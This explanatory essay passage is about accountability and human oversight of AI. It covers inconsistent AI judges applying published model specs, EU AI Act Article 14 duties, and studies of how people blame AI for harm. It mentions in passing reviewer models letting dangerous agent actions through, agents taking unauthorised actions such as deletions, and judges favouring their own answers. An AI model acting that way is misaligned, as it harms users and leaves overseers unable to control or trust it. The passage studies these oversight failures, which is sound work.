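Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company says that experts or the public decided while it keeps most of the control. Blame for a harmful answer then seems to fall partly on people who had little power over it. Predicted verdicts make this easier, since a company can say it gave users what they wanted when it relied on its own estimate of what they wanted. OpenAI took the opposite position after the GPT-4o update and accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

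### What an outsider can check

A regulator or an injured user can uncover such a shift only with access to some record of how the verdicts arose. Each arrangement leaves a different record:

| Source of verdicts | What a company could show an outsider | What would remain hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Instructions, hiring rules and rates of disagreement | How each rater understood the task |
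| Reward model | Its scores on any set of test answers | The criteria behind the scores |
| AI judge with a published constitution | The principles and the judge's instructions | How the judge interprets and weighs the principles |
| Reviewer that logs its reasons | A stated reason for every decision | Whether that was the real reason |

An investigator can ask human raters what they meant, which makes their record the most useful in one respect. She can't question a reward model, but she can run it on pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as length, to check for a bias she already suspects. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions shows the limit of this approach, since tests on ordinary models did not reveal the problem of needless goodbyes.

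A published constitution is easier to criticise than a set of numbers, and anyone can object to its principles before they cause harm. Logged reasons help after the event, as when Anthropic used them to find out why its reviewer had let dangerous actions through.

A log can still fall short as legal evidence. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of a duty to keep records yet fail to show that effective oversight was possible. A reviewer's log that reads "user authorised deletion" would help an investigator much more if it also identified the message that gave permission, the files that the permission covered and the person who could have stopped the command.

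### How consistently judges apply published rules

Publishing the rules reveals less if the verdict depends on which model reads them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three AI judges check 5,000 answers against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. The judges differed, for example, over whether the rules required a disclaimer about financial advice in an answer about algorithms that approve loans.

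Later judges have also differed. In *BMMS* (2026), GPT-4o faced 40 tests of rules it was never supposed to break. A judge from Google found violations in nine, one from Anthropic in 14 and one from OpenAI in 17. Forty tests are too few to give a precise violation rate, but all three judges graded the same records. The strictest judge came from GPT-4o's own maker, whereas in an earlier benchmark, *SpecEval* (2025), two of the three judges slightly favoured their own answers.

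A single judge can contradict itself too. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using a simplified version of the Model Spec with 57 rules. Each judge first checked every rule in a separate request, then all 57 together. If breaking any rule counts as breaking the whole set, the two procedures should give the same result. The results differed in about 40–80% of conversations, depending on the judge.

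In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot says it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given the full set of rules.

Some of this inconsistency comes simply from the number of rules. If a judge wrongly flags each rule 1% of the time, 57 separate requests will produce at least one false alarm in about 44% of conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). The inconsistency rate would therefore tend to rise with the number of rules even if the judge's reading of each rule never changed. But Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts on the same rule in the two settings. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, almost always towards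 leniency.

Many of the largest changes concerned style, such as being concise or warm, where a little leniency does no harm. Others concerned rules that OpenAI gives the highest priority, including one that requires a model to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. A reviewer of coding agents has to enforce much the same rule from a long list of instructions.

The experiment can't show which reading is right, since the whole set may give a judge good reasons to relax one rule. The difference matters for Constitutional AI, whose judge sees one randomly chosen principle at a time. A company could get stricter or looser verdicts from the same published document, depending on how many principles the judge sees at once.

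Forcing the judges to go through the rules one by one made three of the six more consistent and two less so. Training a judge for consistency worked better, as did rewriting the rules to clarify how they interact.

More detailed instructions can make judges agree without making them right. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which legal rules an automated checker could decide. A fuller rubric reduced the share of disputed cases by 30.9 percentage points for the EU AI Act, but mostly by making the models stop making claims they should have made. Replacing the rubric's eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones raised accuracy on the cases the rubric resolved from 57.7% to 75.9%. An outsider would need the rubric's examples as well as its rules to know what standard the judge was applying.

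### What European law requires

The current text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design *high-risk* systems so that people ("natural persons") can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk is a legal category that includes many systems for assessing job applicants or people's creditworthiness. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

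These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set new starting dates in July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

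The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, the provider has to make oversight possible. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, separately restricts important decisions about individuals "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cites a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A company that scores how likely its loan officer is to approve each applicant might therefore be making an automated decision before the officer sees the file.

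### Whether a predictor could count as human oversight

As worded, Article 14 requires the overseer to be a natural person, so a model can't fill that role even if it predicts its user's approval perfectly. The clearest case is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Accurately predicting that they would confirm it would not satisfy that rule.

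For other high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. It lets the provider build in oversight measures that are proportionate to the risk. A reviewing model could be one of those measures if a person could still watch it, overrule it and switch it off. Article 14 also covers systems in use, so it doesn't require people to supply the verdicts that a developer trains a model on.

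Commentators care more about whether a person can intervene than whether one is present. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission takes a similar view in its draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output in practice.

Baum and Laux distinguish a person whose approval the process needs from one who supervises it from outside. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision is the first kind, but if she approves without thinking, she is not overseeing anything. A supervisor who can step in when necessary may protect people better, even though most decisions go ahead without her. In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, most approved a dangerous command, which supports Baum and Laux's doubts that clicking "approve" is enough for oversight.

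Suppose a bank trains a model to predict its loan officer's decisions. If the model decides alone and nobody can intervene, the bank fails Article 14. If the officer signs every prediction without reading it, a person is formally part of each decision, but Baum and Laux would not count this as effective oversight. If the model decides routine cases while the officer checks a random sample and can reverse any decision, the bank has a much better claim to meet Article 14. But most applicants still receive an automated decision that no person has considered, so the bank also needs to satisfy Article 22.

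In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people can exercise part of their oversight before an agent acts. They describe a research leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, so she sets out her values and limits, says when it must consult her, and later inspects what it did and revises the rules. They consider this compatible with Article 14, as a complement to intervention while the agent is working.

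A predictor could help apply such rules and pass doubtful cases to her, but it would then be part of the system she oversees. Written rules and inspection records can also give a false sense of control. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme could become a ritual that satisfies regulators and changes nothing. They add that if effective oversight requires agents that meet the scheme's conditions, and developers can't yet build them, companies should delay high-risk uses.

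### Who must give an account

Baum and colleagues separate answering for a harm from deserving blame for it. The research leader must explain herself if her agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, even if she could not have foreseen that particular mistake. She could have taken precautions earlier, and her role required her to protect confidential work. Her explanation may show that she did nothing wrong. If it doesn't, and she has no excuse, she may deserve blame.

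The company that supplied the agent may have to answer as well. The product is at fault if the agent broke a clear rule the leader wrote, but the leader is at least partly at fault if she never mentioned confidentiality. In the tests of permission reviewers, most unauthorised actions broke a rule that nobody had given the agent, so under this scheme many such cases would at first be blamed on the user's instructions. But a provider that knows users leave out obvious limits, and sells a model to fill them in, has surely taken on part of the duty to supply those limits.

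Baum and colleagues also argue that holding one party more responsible doesn't make another less responsible. The leader and the company can each owe a full account of the same accident. This is an ethical argument, and they leave open who should pay compensation.

Courts often have to divide fault into shares. A 2026 Colorado law requires this in discrimination cases about important decisions that certain automated systems materially influenced. Developers and deployers each bear fault according to their part in the harm, and the AI system gets no share.

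### Whom people blame

Ordinary people often do assign some of the fault to the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to a harm, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. In one story, a scammer cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos, and her husband believed a fake kidnapping call without checking it. About 36% of participants gave some fault to the AI.

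The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked participants to divide the blame again among the company, the user and the victim. In 27–73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user, rather than all of it going to the company. The figure depends on how one calculates the shift.

How the AI's share of the fault is divided affects the victim's compensation. In an invented case with a $100,000 loss, a juror assigns 40% of the fault to the company, 30% to the AI, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. The victim's damages are reduced only by her own share of the fault. If the company takes on all of the AI's 30%, she can recover $90,000. If the company, the user and the victim each take on 10 points, she can recover only $80,000, with the company owing $50,000 and the user $30,000.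 If the user has no money, the victim receives $50,000.

Researchers have also tested how the division of work affects blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second decided on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more, whether it was a person or an AI. By analogy, a user who gives an agent a general task may escape much of the public's blame for a harmful method the agent chose, even though the agent can't answer for it.

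Following an AI's advice gives a person little protection from blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people who followed selfish advice shifted slightly less responsibility onto an AI adviser than onto a human one, by about two points on the study's scale. This difference did not affect how severely participants punished the people who followed the advice. Nguyen and colleagues relate their own findings to the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator bears too much of the responsibility for an automated system's failure. An employee who signs whatever a model recommends could be in that position, held responsible for decisions she had no real chance to examine.

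None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a predicted approval. To isolate it, researchers could describe the same database deletion to several groups, changing only whether the user approved the command, a model approved it for her, or she approved it on the model's recommendation. They could also vary whether she chose that arrangement or received it by default.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest changing the law to hold companies and users *jointly and severally liable* when they use generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. In the invented case, she could recover the full $80,000 from the company and leave it to pursue the user. The change would not restore the $10,000 she lost when the juror moved part of the AI's blame to her.
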